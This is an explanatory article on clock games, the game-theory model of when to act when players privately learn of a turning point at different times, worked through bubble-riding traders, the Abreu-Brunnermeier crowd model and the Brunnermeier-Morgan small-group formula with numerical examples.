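# Clock games: deciding when to act when each player learns at a different time that the moment has come

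## What a clock game is

A clock game is a problem in game theory about when to act. Something changes at a date that nobody observes directly. Each player later learns privately of the change, at a different time from the others, and must decide how long to wait before making her only move. Waiting raises the payoff, but only a limited number of players can collect it. Economists built the model to explain why well-informed investors hold on to shares they know are overpriced, and have since proposed it for currency attacks, bank runs, revolutions and product launches.

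Suppose six traders each own one share of the same company. The price starts at 1 and rises 2 percent a day, compounded continuously. For a while the company's true value rises with it. On day 130 the value stops growing, at about 13.5, but the price keeps rising because less careful buyers continue to pay more. None of the six sees this happen, but each learns of it privately on some day in the next 50, say on days 134, 141, 150, 163, 170 and 178. A trader who gets the news learns that the share is overpriced, but not how long it has been. The first three to sell get the price on the day they sell. The third sale brings the price down, and the other three traders get 13.5.

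Suppose all six plan to sell ten days after their news. The first sells on day 144 at 17.8 and the second on day 151 at 20.5. The third, call her Ruth, heard on day 150 and sells on day 160 at 24.5. Her sale ends the game, and the remaining three get 13.5 before they have heard that anything was wrong. Ruth did best of the six. Although she had no way of knowing it on day 160, the next trader would not have sold until day 173, so she would have got about 31 by waiting until day 172, but only 13.5 by waiting until day 174.

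Day 130 is the *turning point* of this game, and the news that reaches each trader is her *private signal*. Her clock starts when the signal arrives, which is where the name comes from. The other terms, with the symbols that go with them, are these:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| t0 | Turning point: the unknown date of the change | Day 130 |
| λ | Rate at which the turning point arrives | 1 percent a day |
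| η | Window of awareness: the time after t0 within which every player gets the signal | 50 days |
| τ | Waiting time between getting the signal and moving | 10 days |
| g | Growth rate of the payoff from moving | 2 percent a day |
| r | Ordinary rate of return | 0 |
| B | The bubble's share of the price | 33 percent on day 150 |
| I | Number of players | 6 |
| K | Critical number: how many must move to end the game | 3 |
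| κ | Critical share, K divided by I, or the equivalent share of a crowd | One half |

In *Clock Games*, Brunnermeier and Morgan (2008) had students play the game for money, using the same group size, critical number and rates.

### The pull to wait and the fear of being late

Most timing games in economics belong to one of two families. In a *preemption game*, the first to move gets the most, as in a race to patent an invention. In a *war of attrition*, the last to move gets the most, as when two animals contest a piece of food, both lose energy every minute they stay, and the one that stays longer gets it. Park and Smith (2008), in *Caller Number Five and related timing games*, distinguish the two by whether having more players move before you helps, as in a war of attrition, or hurts, as in a preemption game.

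A clock game has some of each. Up to the critical number, a later place in the queue brings a higher payoff, which is why Ruth, selling third, beat the two who sold before her. A player one place further back loses that gain. Park and Smith had already studied payoffs that peak somewhere in the middle of the queue, but mainly for players who all have the same information. Anderson, Smith and Park (2017), in *Rushes in Large Timing Games*, later showed that when payoffs first rise and then fall with a player's place in a large crowd, a sudden rush of players must occur in equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by being the only one to switch). So moves can bunch together because of the payoffs, without any player learning from another's move.

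The clock game adds Ruth's uncertainty about her place in the queue. Suppose she did know the true value on day 150. The price is then 20.1 and the value 13.5, so being too late would lose her a third of the price. Waiting another day earns 2 percent, which is worth the risk if the chance of the game ending that day is below about 6 percent. By day 170 a late trader would lose 55 percent of the price, so Ruth should tolerate a daily chance of only 3.6 percent. Economists call this chance the *hazard rate* when it is measured over the next instant, given that the game has not ended yet. Solving a clock game mostly means working out the hazard rate when everybody else is doing the same calculation.

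Selling too soon is also a mistake. A nervous trader who sold on day 100 would have got 7.4 for a share that was going to be worth 13.5.

Private information can also reduce the pressure to preempt rivals in games other than clock games. In *Preemption Games*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011) studied patent races in which rivals cannot see each other's progress. They found that secrecy reduces the fear of being beaten and slows the disclosure of new technology.

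### Why nobody can tell whether she is early

Ruth gets her signal on day 150 and knows that the window of awareness is 50 days long, so the turning point came between day 100 and day 150. She is the first to know if it came on day 150, and the last if it came on day 100. She can't tell where she falls in the order, but she knows that everyone else will have heard by day 200.

She can calculate the odds that she heard early or late. On each day that the value was still growing, it had a 1 percent chance of stalling, so a stall around day 100 is somewhat likelier than 50 more days of growth followed by a stall. With these numbers, the chance that she heard in the later half of the window is about 56 percent. The traders who heard on days 134 and 178 calculate the same odds for themselves, so the calendar date does not help. *Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage* (Abreu and Brunnermeier,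 2002) uses a constant arrival rate and a uniform window so that every player faces the same problem, with time counted from her own signal.

Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran George Soros's Quantum Fund, described the same predicament. He stayed in internet stocks in 2000 although he thought them overvalued, and *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) quotes him as saying, "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth."

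### Mutual knowledge, common knowledge and the missing last day

A fact is *mutual knowledge* in a group if everyone knows it. It is *common knowledge* if, in addition, everyone knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that, and so on without end. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) retells a puzzle that shows why the difference matters. Two children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not her own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, which both can already see. He then asks, repeatedly, whether either can prove that she herself is muddy. Both say no the first time. Each then reasons that if her own forehead were clean, the other child would have seen no mud and said yes at once, so both say yes the second time. Without the father's announcement, they could never have worked this out,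 because neither would have known that the other knew at least one of them was muddy.

The six traders get no such announcement. Ruth knows on day 150 that the share is overpriced. By day 200, when the window must have closed, she can be sure that all the others know it too. But as far as she knows, some of them may have learned it only that day, and they would need another 50 days to be sure about everyone else. So she must wait until day 250 to be certain that everyone knows that everyone knows. Each further level takes another 50 days, and there are infinitely many levels. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Abreu and Brunnermeier find the same sequence of levels in a crowd of traders, where each level takes as long as the signal needs to reach the critical share of them.

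This matters because the classic argument against bubbles works backward from a last day that everyone agrees on. Suppose the price would fall 200 days after the turning point even if nobody sold, and that on day 130 the stock exchange publicly announced that the value had just stopped growing. All six traders would then know that the last day is day 330. If they all plan to sell on that day, six sellers compete for three places and each has an even chance of missing out. A trader who sells an instant earlier is certain to get almost the same price, so all six plan to do that instead. The same argument applies to each earlier moment, all the way back to day 130, which leaves no time for a bubble to grow. Game theorists call this reasoning *backward induction*.

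Without the announcement, the last day is still day 330, but Ruth can only place it between day 300 and day 350. The trader who heard on day 170 places it between day 320 and day 370. Neither knows the other's range. The argument then has no agreed date to start from, which Brunnermeier and Morgan give as the reason it does not appear in clock games with hidden moves.

Traders still reason about one another. If everyone else planned to hold on until the end, Ruth would want to sell somewhat earlier. If everyone thinks that way, the fall comes sooner, and she should sell sooner still. Abreu and Brunnermeier traced these rounds of reasoning to their limit for a large crowd. When the signals are spread out widely enough, the rounds after the first change nothing. Otherwise, each round shortens the wait by less than the one before, because an earlier fall is also smaller, and the wait settles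 above zero. This reasoning can shorten the bubble but does not eliminate it.

### Where the idea came from

According to *Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2023), the philosopher David Lewis coined the term "common knowledge" in 1969 and Robert Aumann brought it into economics in 1976. Clocks entered through computer science, when Halpern and Moses studied what a network of machines can jointly know if messages take an uncertain time to arrive. In their simplest example, one machine, R2, sends a message to another, D2, and the message arrives either at once or after a short fixed delay. R2 has to wait out the delay to be sure that D2 has the message. D2 cannot tell whether R2 has finished waiting, and every further level of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes one more delay, so the machines never reach common knowledge. The obstacle is uncertainty about the delay rather than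 its length. If the delay were always the same, or if both machines shared a clock and the message carried the time of sending, common knowledge would follow almost immediately. Similarly, if each trader's signal had read "the value stopped growing on day 130", that fact would have become common knowledge by day 180.

Taken literally, the result implies that two people shaking hands on a deal never have common knowledge of the deal. Gonczarowski and Moses blame the definition, which requires everyone to come to know at the same instant. They propose to ask instead what each person knows at an event of her own, such as sending or receiving a letter. By that standard, the six traders would seem to have common knowledge that the share is overpriced, each as she gets her signal. This would not help Ruth much, because she needs to know when the others got their signals.

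Morris (1995), in *Co-operation and Timing*, brought separate clocks into economics. In his model, N players choose at every moment whether to work or shirk, and work pays off only while all of them are working. Each sees only her own clock, and the clocks start at slightly different times. Suppose some players do start working, and consider the lowest clock reading at which any of them starts. When a player's clock shows that reading, the others can all be working only if no other clock is behind hers, and the chance of that is one in N. With six players, if the effort of working outweighs a sixth of the benefit she gets when everyone works, she prefers to wait. So nobody ever starts, even if the clocks differ by only a thousandth of a second. Morris also sketched a version in which conditions become right at a random time and each player learns of it a little later, which is close to a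 clock game.

Morris's players want only to act together. Abreu and Brunnermeier added rivalry. In their market it takes a critical share κ of the informed traders to bring the price down, since none of them has the money to do it alone, but no more than that share can get out in time. With this rivalry the traders do act, but late, whereas Morris's players never act. The 2002 paper deals with a mispricing that stays the same size and is costly to bet against. Abreu and Brunnermeier called the danger of betting before enough others do *synchronization risk*, and offered it as a reason why professionals might not bet against a price they agree is wrong. (Their example was the website Priceline.com, which in April 1999 had a higher market value than all the major US airlines together.) In the 2003 paper the price keeps growing at rate g, above the ordinary return r, even after the turning point.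 The gap between price and true value therefore widens, and holding the share is itself profitable for as long as the bubble lasts. In both papers the staggered signals can also stand for differences of opinion among traders, which makes the model easier to apply but harder to test.

Both papers assume so many traders that no single one affects the outcome. Brunnermeier and Morgan instead assumed I players, few enough that each one's move affects the outcome, and called the resulting model a clock game.

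Brunnermeier and Morgan's slides for *Clock Games* include an example of a firm with a new high-tech product. The firm gains by waiting until production gets cheaper but loses if a rival enters first. An AI developer deciding when to release a new capability may face a similar choice, without knowing how many rivals have already reached the same point.

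## Finding when a large crowd will move

With six traders, even someone who knew the turning point could not say when the price would fall, because the signals arrive on random days. In a very large crowd, this randomness averages out. If a steady share of the crowd receives the signal each day, the turning point alone determines how many traders know by any date, so it is the only thing a trader has to guess. Abreu and Brunnermeier solved the game for such a crowd in *Bubbles and Crashes*, and their formula for the waiting time takes only a few steps to derive.

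### The price, the news and the crowd

The price of a stock is 1 on day 0 and grows at rate g, so that it reaches e^(gt) on day t. Money kept elsewhere earns r, which is less than g. Until the turning point t0, the true value of the stock grows as fast as its price. There is a constant chance λ per day that it stops keeping up. From then on a share B of the price is bubble, and B rises with every day that passes. Abreu and Brunnermeier allow it to rise along any increasing path. In the simplest case, which all the numbers below assume, the true value grows at r after t0, so

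B = 1 − e^(−(g − r)(t − t0)).

Less careful buyers keep the price on its path. Abreu and Brunnermeier had in mind episodes like the railway, electricity and internet booms, when a real invention persuaded people that growth would stay high forever. In the model, these buyers take whatever the careful traders sell, but they run out of money once a share κ of the careful traders has sold. The price then drops immediately to the true value. If more traders try to sell at that instant than the buyers can absorb, a random draw determines who still gets the old price.

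A share 1/η of the careful traders gets the signal on each day from t0 to t0 + η, so a share κ has received it by t0 + ηκ. From then on, the traders who know could bring the price down by selling together. If they never do, the bubble bursts anyway T days after t0, when its share of the price has reached a maximum, Bmax. Abreu and Brunnermeier point out that a last date is about the least favourable assumption for bubbles, because backward induction can start from that date.

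Traders cannot see others selling until the selling reaches κ. If the price fell a little with every sale, everyone could work out t0. Visible price drops and public news change the game. The traders are indifferent to risk and pay a small fee for each trade, so instead of selling gradually, each holds as much as she can until the day she sells everything.

### The sell-out condition

Suppose a trader is about to sell and considers holding on for another hour. If the price survives the hour, she gains the extra growth, g − r, on the value of her stock. If it falls, she loses the share B. The chance of a fall depends on the hazard rate h, as she estimates it from her own signal and from what she expects the others to do. The hour is worth waiting if h times B is less than g − r. She should therefore hold while

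h < (g − r)/B

and sell as soon as h is larger.

The left side is the danger she thinks she is in, and the right side is the most danger she will accept while staying in the market. Fast growth raises this limit because each day out of the market then costs her more. A bigger bubble lowers it because she has more to lose. Ruth's limits of about 6 percent on day 150 and 3.6 percent on day 170 follow from this ratio.

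A trader who does not know t0 does not know B either. But she needs only the size the bubble would have if it burst at that moment, and she can work this out from the others' plans.

In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, a trader who has sold never buys back in. She would do so only if traders who heard a little later than she did, and who have also sold by then, bought back in before her. Those traders would in turn be waiting for others who heard later still, so nobody goes back. As a contrast, they recall that Isaac Newton sold his South Sea stock in 1720 at a profit of £3,500, then bought back in and ended up losing £20,000.

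### How the others' plans set the hazard rate

This example uses the same growth rates as the example of the six traders (g = 2 percent a day, r = 0, λ = 1 percent a day), but the crowd is large and the window of awareness is 90 days long. Half the crowd must sell to bring the price down, so ηκ is 45 days.

Suppose that every trader waits τ days after her signal to sell. The trader who completes the critical half gets her signal on day t0 + 45 and sells on day t0 + 45 + τ, when the price falls.

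Now take a trader who heard on day 150. All she knew then was that the turning point came between day 60 and day 150. On day 150 + τ, when her own turn to sell arrives, the price is still up. The turning point therefore cannot have come before day 105, since the price would have fallen by now. That leaves 45 possible days. If the true one is day 105, the price is about to fall at this moment, and if all 45 days were equally likely, the hazard rate would be 1 in 45, or 2.2 percent a day. Early turning points are somewhat likelier than late ones, for the reason that applied to Ruth, and this raises the rate to about 2.8 percent. In general, at the moment a trader sells,

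h = λ/(1 − e^(−ληκ)).

The waiting time has dropped out of the formula. If everybody waits longer, the fall comes later, but a trader who reaches her selling date is exactly as unsure of her place in the queue as before. Longer waits only make the bubble larger when it bursts, so the same 2.8 percent threatens a bigger loss. The waiting time settles where she can just afford that risk, which happens when h equals (g − r)/B. Solving for B gives the bubble's share of the price on the day of the crash:

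B* = (g − r)(1 − e^(−ληκ))/λ.

In the example, B* is 72 percent, which makes the price about 3.6 times the true value. A price that grows 2 percent a day faster than the value needs about 64.5 days to get that far ahead. The critical half took 45 of those days to hear the news, so each trader must be waiting about 19.5 days. Written out in full, the waiting time is

τ* = [1/(g − r)] ln[λ/(λ − (g − r)(1 − e^(−ληκ)))] − ηκ.

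### What the wait is worth

A trader in this example sells 19.5 days after she hears. If the others all wait that long too, the bubble always bursts at the same size, so the hazard rate at which she should sell stays at 2.8 percent. On the day she hears, the hazard rate is only 2.1 percent. Each further day the price survives rules out some of the earliest possible turning points, and those that remain put the crash closer. The rate rises to 2.4 percent after ten days and reaches 2.8 percent on the day she sells. If she held on until day 40, it would reach 4.6 percent.

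A trader who hears while the price is still up has about a 63 percent chance of selling in time. On average, waiting earns her only about 5 percent more than selling immediately, and it carries more than a one-in-three chance of losing most of the price. Only someone indifferent to risk would accept that. Abreu and Brunnermeier say that traders who dislike risk would sell gradually instead, and that their main results do not depend on all-or-nothing selling. The figure of 19.5 days, however, does depend on traders being indifferent to risk.

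Traders in the crowd do unequally well. Those who get the signal first sell at about 1.5 times the true value, and the last to sell before the fall get 3.6 times. When the price falls, 22 percent of the crowd have had their signal but are still waiting to sell, and another 28 percent have not had it. Both groups are left with the true value. The profits of those who sold in time come from less careful buyers, who bought from them near the peak price. This is why Abreu and Brunnermeier regard the failure to sell together as a blessing for the careful traders.

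In lecture slides on the model, Brunnermeier shows that a pattern in which every trader sells as soon as she hears cannot last. Under that pattern, the price would fall 45 days after the turning point, when the bubble made up 59 percent of the price. A loss of that size justifies selling only if the hazard rate is above 3.4 percent, and a trader who has just heard faces a rate of 2.8 percent. She would do better to hold for another ten days or so while the others sell.

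### Wide windows and bubbles that nobody bursts

The window matters a great deal. For the table, we keep the other numbers the same and assume that the bubble bursts by itself 200 days after the turning point if too few traders have sold by then.

| Window of awareness η | Waiting time | Days from t0 to the fall | Price relative to true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.1 days | 5.1 | 1.1 |
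| 50 days | 4.2 days | 29.2 | 1.8 |
| 90 days | 19.5 days | 64.5 | 3.6 |
| 120 days | 56.3 days | 116.3 | 10.2 |
| 140 days | 132.5 days | 200 | 54.6 |

The critical share κ has the same effect as the length of the window, because the formulas contain only the product of the two. A crowd with a 50-day window in which 90 percent must sell to burst the bubble waits exactly as long as one with a 90-day window in which half must sell. Faster price growth also makes the bubble bigger, because each day out of the market costs a trader more.

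With a 140-day window, the traders never bring the price down. Abreu and Brunnermeier show that this happens whenever

λ/(1 − e^(−ληκ)) ≤ (g − r)/Bmax.

The left side is the hazard rate from other traders' selling, which here is 1.99 percent a day. The right side is the highest hazard rate a trader will tolerate when the bubble is as big as it can get, which is 2.04 percent a day. The risk that others will sell is therefore never enough to make her sell. She still fears the last date, which she cannot place exactly, so she sells 132.5 days after her signal. By day 200 only 48 percent of traders have sold, just short of the half required, and the bubble bursts for reasons unrelated to their selling.

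At the other extreme, traders may sell as soon as they get their signal. When the true value grows at r after t0, they hold on past their signal only if g − r is greater than λ. Otherwise selling at once is better, because good times end too often or the bubble pays too little. Pérez and Santos note a problem with the condition g − r > λ in *Bubbles and Manias*, which is that it makes the expected present value of the stock at t0 infinite.

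The table also shows why the durations shouldn't be taken literally. Lengthening the window of awareness from 90 to 120 days nearly triples the overpricing, and nobody can measure that window to within a month. The model gives much stronger support for the claim that well-informed traders will ride a bubble than for any estimate of how long they will ride it.

### Why backward induction shortens the ride without ending it

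In the example with the 90-day window, the last date is 200 days after the turning point. If t0 were common knowledge, the price would fall at once by backward induction, as it would for the six traders after a public announcement.

We can run the same argument when each trader knows only her own signal. If nobody else ever sold, the price would fall on day t0 + 200, and she would do best to sell 132.5 days after her signal. But if everyone does that, half the crowd will have sold by day t0 + 177.5, so the price will fall earlier and she should wait only 111 days. If everyone waits 111 days, she should wait 91, and so on. The middle column of the table shows these rounds. The right-hand column starts from the opposite guess, that all the other traders sell as soon as they get their signals.

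| Round of reasoning | Best wait, starting from "nobody sells" | Best wait, starting from "everyone sells at once" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132.5 days | 9.8 days |
| 2 | 111.0 days | 14.3 days |
| 3 | 91.0 days | 16.6 days |
| 5 | 57.8 days | 18.6 days |
| 8 | 30.0 days | 19.3 days |
| Limit | 19.5 days | 19.5 days |

Both columns end at the same place. Backward induction removes 113 days from the first plan but cannot remove the last 19.5. The bubble shrinks with each round, while the hazard rate a trader faces when she sells never rises above 2.8 percent a day. Eventually the potential loss is too small for that risk to justify selling any earlier.

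With the 140-day window, the argument stops after one round. If everyone waits 132.5 days, the bubble still lasts until day 200, as it would if nobody sold, so the waiting time doesn't need revising.

A share κ of the traders reaches the nth level of mutual knowledge only on day t0 + nηκ. In the example, half the crowd reaches the first level 45 days after the turning point and would reach the second after 90, but the price falls after 64.5. The crash therefore comes before half the crowd knows that half the crowd knows.

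With the 140-day window, half the crowd reach the second level on day t0 + 140, but the price keeps rising for another 60 days, so reaching that level is not what ends a bubble. A trader needs to know how soon the others will sell, and she cannot learn that from being certain that they have heard.

### Why this is not a coordination game

A trader cannot bring the price down alone, so the clock game looks like a coordination problem. The standard method for such problems in economics is *global games*, which Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced in 1993. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, explain it with two people who are deciding whether to invest in a project. Investing pays θ if both do it and θ − 1 if only one does. Staying out pays nothing. If both know that θ is 0.6, it is an equilibrium for both to invest, and it is also an equilibrium for neither to invest.

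Suppose instead that each person sees θ with a small random error. Someone who sees a number below 0 expects to lose money whatever the other person does, so she stays out. Someone who sees a number just above 0 thinks there is a nearly even chance that the other saw a number below 0, so she stays out too. Repeating this argument rules out investing at any number below one half, and a similar argument starting from 1 rules out staying out at any number above one half. However small the errors are, the only remaining rule is to invest when the number you see is above one half. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003), in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, extended the result to any number of players and actions.

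Morris (2014), in *Coordination, timing and common knowledge*, argues that when players cannot all move at once, the effect on coordination is much like that of imperfect information in a game with a single move, so it is natural to try this method on clock games. The method works on his earlier game of working and shirking, but not on Abreu and Brunnermeier's game.

The obstacle is *strategic complementarity*, which Yildiz's 2024 lecture *Global Games* lists among the method's main assumptions. It means that an action becomes more attractive to each player as more of the others take it. Investing in the joint project meets this condition, but selling in a clock game does not, partly because only a share κ of the crowd can get the high price, so a trader who joins a sale that is already big enough may get nothing for it.

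A subtler reason involves what traders learn from the price. The trader who heard on day 150 might think of selling on day 160. If everyone else sells on hearing the news, she can infer from the price still being up that the turning point came after day 115. Fewer than half the crowd have then heard, and she faces a hazard rate of about 3.4 percent a day. At that rate she is almost indifferent between selling and holding.

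Suppose instead that the others have all been holding, and that everyone who has heard will sell on day 160. She can infer nothing from the price still being up, since nobody has sold yet. The turning point may have come as early as day 60, and there is a 71 percent chance that more than half the crowd are about to sell. She should sell before they do. The others have sold less than in the first case, yet she has far more reason to sell. Abreu and Brunnermeier use an example of this kind to show that complementarity fails.

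This is consistent with the table of reasoning rounds, in which longer waits by the others always made the trader wait longer. In that table, everyone waited the same amount of time after her own signal. But complementarity has to hold for every pattern of selling, including one in which all the traders sell on a single date.

The two kinds of game also behave differently when the uncertainty becomes very small. The investment example has two equilibria when players know θ exactly, but this jumps to one as soon as there is the slightest error in what they know. In the clock game, an immediate fall is the only equilibrium even when everyone knows t0, because each player fears being beaten. As the window of awareness narrows, the bubble shrinks steadily toward that outcome, and with a 10-day window the price gets only 11 percent above the true value.

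### Why there is only one answer

Abreu and Brunnermeier could not use global games to show that the traders have only one equilibrium, so they had to show it another way. Agreeing to sell on a memorable date, such as Friday, 13 April 2001, would not be a second equilibrium. If more traders planned to sell that day than the buyers could absorb, some would get only the low price, so each would prefer to sell on the Thursday. A date that everyone can foresee therefore does not change how long the traders wait.

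Traders also cannot settle into waits of different lengths when selling bursts the bubble. The trader who waits longest faces a higher hazard rate on her selling date than the trader who waits least faces on hers, and the bubble she could be caught in is at least as big. The danger cannot exactly balance the extra growth for both of them, so at least one would want to change her plan. The only exceptions are traders who hear very early. In the example, anyone who hears before day 45 waits until day 64.5, because the turning point cannot have come before day 0 and so the price is safe until then.

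The proof relies on Abreu and Brunnermeier's assumption that when a trader sells, everyone who heard before her has already sold or is selling at the same moment. This is plausible, since a trader who heard earlier estimates a lower true value and has more reason to sell. They suspected that the assumption follows from the rest of the model but could not prove it.

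## Finding the waiting time in a small group with hidden moves

Many situations that clock games are meant to fit involve a few large players rather than a crowd in which no single trader matters. A currency's fall, for example, may depend on a handful of large funds, each of which learns separately that the country's reserves are shrinking. Money left in the country keeps earning unusually high returns until enough of the funds have pulled out to force a devaluation. Brunnermeier and Morgan use this example to introduce their version of the game, in which every player is large enough to affect the outcome.

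The game has the same rules as Ruth's, with I players and K places at the high price. Since r is zero, the true value stays flat after the turning point, and everyone who misses the high price gets e^(gt0). Each player's signal is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the window, regardless of when the others' signals arrive. The last date is late enough that the players' sales always end the game before it. No player sees the others sell.

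### Selling dates as asking prices

The price follows a known schedule, so a trader who chooses a date also chooses a price. When Ruth planned to sell on day 160, she was in effect asking for 24.5. Brunnermeier and Morgan use this to turn the game into an auction, which is easier to solve.

Suppose that each of the six traders, on getting her signal, writes down an asking price and seals it in an envelope. At the end, an auctioneer opens the envelopes, pays the three lowest bidders what they asked for, and gives the other three the true value. With the signals from Ruth's game and a ten-day wait, the asking prices would be 17.8, 20.5, 24.5, 31.8, 36.6 and 42.9. The auctioneer would pay the first three prices and give the other traders 13.5 each, as in the original game. Waiting longer corresponds to asking a higher price, which pays more if it wins but is less likely to win.

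This resembles an auction in which builders compete for three identical contracts and the lowest bids win. But a losing builder knows what her time is worth elsewhere. A losing trader gets the true value, which is the same for all six traders and which each can only estimate roughly from her signal when she bids. Each trader also has a minimum bid, the price on the day of her signal, because she can't act on news she hasn't yet received.

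A trader loses nothing by committing to a plan in advance. While she waits, she can learn only that the game is still going, and her plan matters only if it is. In theory, then, committing in advance and deciding in real time are the same game. But Kang and Camerer (2018), in *Measured anxiety affects choices in experimental “clock” games*, found that players sold sooner when they decided in real time than when they committed in advance.

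### What one more day is worth

Ruth misses out only if three of the other five traders sell before she does. Let h be the chance per day that the third of those five sells, given that at most two have sold so far. As in the crowd, she should sell when the growth from waiting a little longer just matches the expected loss:

h × E[B] = g.

E[B] is the average size of the bubble if the game ends at that moment. We use an average because, with six traders, the third sale can come early or late in the window, which changes B. The crowd's condition has no average because the price in that case falls a fixed time after the turning point.

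To find h, suppose that all six wait the same time τ. They then sell in the order in which they heard. The danger to Ruth at the moment she sells is that the third of the other five signals arrived at the same moment as hers. If her signal came a fraction u of the way through the window, the chance of this is

30u²(1 − u)²/η per day.

Of the other five players, two must have heard before her, one at the same moment and two after her. There are 30 ways to assign the five to those roles.

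Ruth doesn't know u, so she averages over all its possible values, with slightly more weight on large ones because early turning points are more likely. With a 90-day window, the average is 1.09 percent a day. The chance that at most two of the others heard before her, so that the game is still going when she sells, is 40.5 percent. Dividing 1.09 percent by 40.5 percent gives a hazard rate of 2.69 percent a day.

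As in the crowd, the hazard rate h does not depend on the waiting time τ, so only one common waiting time balances the gain from waiting against the expected loss. At a growth rate of 2 percent and a hazard rate of 2.69 percent, the average loss has to be 74.3 percent of the price.

The auction equation also has solutions in which the wait changes with the calendar date. If the wait shrinks over time, traders eventually have to ask for less than the minimum bid. If it grows, it eventually runs past the last date. Only a constant wait can go on indefinitely. Brunnermeier and Morgan also checked that no trader could gain by departing far from it. The longer a trader stays beyond her selling date, the higher the hazard rate and the expected loss.

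As in the crowd, traders who hear very early are an exception, and here they include everyone who hears before day η. With a 90-day window, someone who hears on day 45 must have heard in the first half of the window, and by the same equation she should wait about 31 days instead of 23. With a 1 percent arrival rate, this exception covers about a third of all signals.

### The formula and the Kummer function

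Brunnermeier and Morgan reduce the solution to one line:

τ = (1/g) ln[λΦ(K, I, −η(g − λ)) / (g − (g − λ)Φ(K, I, ηλ))].

Φ is the *Kummer function*, named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Ernst Kummer. Here it has a simple meaning. Take the signals of the other I − 1 players, pick out the Kth to arrive, and let u be how far into the window it falls, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Then Φ(K, I, x) is the average value of e^(xu). Written as an integral, it is

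Φ(K, I, x) = [(I − 1)!/((K − 1)!(I − K − 1)!)] ∫ e^(xu) u^(K−1) (1 − u)^(I−K−1) du,

with u running from 0 to 1. Everything apart from e^(xu) is the weight given to each position u. For six traders and three places, the weight is the 30u²(1 − u)² from Ruth's calculation, which is largest in the middle of the window.

The average position of that Kth signal is K/I, or κ. In a very large crowd the signal always falls exactly there, so Φ becomes e^(κx). Putting this into the formula gives Abreu and Brunnermeier's waiting time. The hazard rate in a small group is λ/(1 − 1/Φ(K, I, ηλ)), and replacing Φ with e^(ληκ) likewise gives the crowd's version.

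Nobody has to work out the integral, because the function is also the sum of a series:

Φ(K, I, x) = 1 + (K/I)x + [K(K + 1)/(I(I + 1))] x²/2! + …

Each further term multiplies in another factor at the top and bottom of the fraction, and the terms soon become negligible.

### The wait for six traders

For I = 6, K = 3, g = 2 percent, λ = 1 percent and η = 90 days, both ηλ and η(g − λ) equal 0.9. The two sums are

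Φ(3, 6, 0.9) = 1 + 0.45 + 0.1157 + 0.0217 + 0.0033 + … = 1.591

Φ(3, 6, −0.9) = 1 − 0.45 + 0.1157 − 0.0217 + 0.0033 − … = 0.647.

The waiting time is then

τ = (1/0.02) ln[(0.01 × 0.647)/(0.02 − 0.01 × 1.591)] = 50 ln(1.582) = 22.9 days.

We can check this against the 74.3 percent. Suppose the third of the other five signals arrived at the same moment as Ruth's. The true value was then, on average, 40.7 percent of the price (0.647 divided by 1.591). She can accept an average loss of 74.3 percent, so she can wait until the value is 25.7 percent of the price. At 2 percent a day, the price takes 22.9 days to get that far ahead.

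With the 50-day window of Ruth's game, the same steps give 4.8 days, so the ten days that she and the others waited was too long to be an equilibrium. If the other five wait ten days, Ruth does best to wait about six and a half. The others can work this out too, so they will also want to sell sooner. The undercutting stops at 4.8 days, where the three who sell in time each get about 10 percent less than they would have if everyone had waited ten days.

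### What makes the wait longer or shorter

Each row of the table changes one or more features of the game but keeps g at 2 percent and λ at 1 percent. The fifth column, g divided by the hazard rate, is the average loss a trader will risk when she sells.

| Traders (I) | Places (K) | Window (η) | Hazard rate per day | Average loss risked | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 90 days | 2.69% | 74% | 22.9 days |
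| 6 | 3 | 50 days | 4.45% | 45% | 4.8 days |
| 6 | 2 | 90 days | 3.72% | 54% | 8.5 days |
| 6 | 4 | 90 days | 2.18% | 92% | 63.9 days |
| 7 | 3 | 90 days | 3.04% | 66% | 14.9 days |
| 12 | 3 | 90 days | 4.85% | 41% | 4.1 days |

A wider window lengthens the wait because it makes the others' selling dates harder to guess. If Ruth knew when the decisive rival would sell, she would sell an instant earlier, and that rival would then try to sell before her. The six signals are on average about 7 days apart in a 50-day window and about 13 days apart in a 90-day one. When the signals are further apart, waiting one more day is less likely to let a rival sell before her. Each day still adds 2 percent to the price, so she can wait longer.

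More places also lengthen the wait, because more of the other traders have to sell before Ruth is shut out. Going from three places to four nearly triples the wait. With five places for six traders, the hazard rate is only 1.88 percent a day, less than the growth rate. As with the crowd's 140-day window, the risk of being shut out is then never enough to make her sell, so the formula has no finite answer and the last date matters. The same happens with three places once the window is longer than about 132 days.

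The wait is shorter when more traders compete for the same places. Adding a seventh trader shortens it by eight days, and doubling the group to twelve cuts it to about four days. With more traders in the window, three of them are likely to have heard early, so a trader who has just heard is more likely to be too late.

A small change in the hazard rate changes the wait a lot when the hazard rate is close to the growth rate. In the table, the hazard rates for three and four places differ by only half a percentage point a day, but the waits differ by 41 days. As with the crowd, the direction of each effect is therefore more reliable than its size. Brunnermeier and Morgan proved that the wait rises with η and K and falls with I whenever the formula has a finite answer.

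### Six traders compared with a crowd

Adding traders without adding places increases competition, so we have to keep the critical share fixed to see the effect of group size alone. The waits below assume a 90-day window and that half the group is needed to end the game.

| Traders | Places | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 24.4 days |
| 6 | 3 | 22.9 days |
| 12 | 6 | 21.3 days |
| 60 | 30 | 19.9 days |
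| Very large crowd | Half | 19.5 days |

Traders in a small group wait longer because their signals arrive further apart. In a large crowd, if just under half have sold, the next trader sells an instant later and the price falls. If two of Ruth's five rivals have sold, the third may not sell for another week or two, so being one sale away from the fall is less dangerous for her. The hazard rate is 2.69 percent a day for six traders and 2.76 percent for the crowd, which accounts for the entire 3.4-day difference in waiting time.

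The order never reverses because the Kummer function Φ is an average of exponentials. The crowd's formula contains the exponential of the average instead, which is always smaller. A larger Φ raises the numerator of the waiting-time formula and lowers the denominator, and both changes lengthen the wait.

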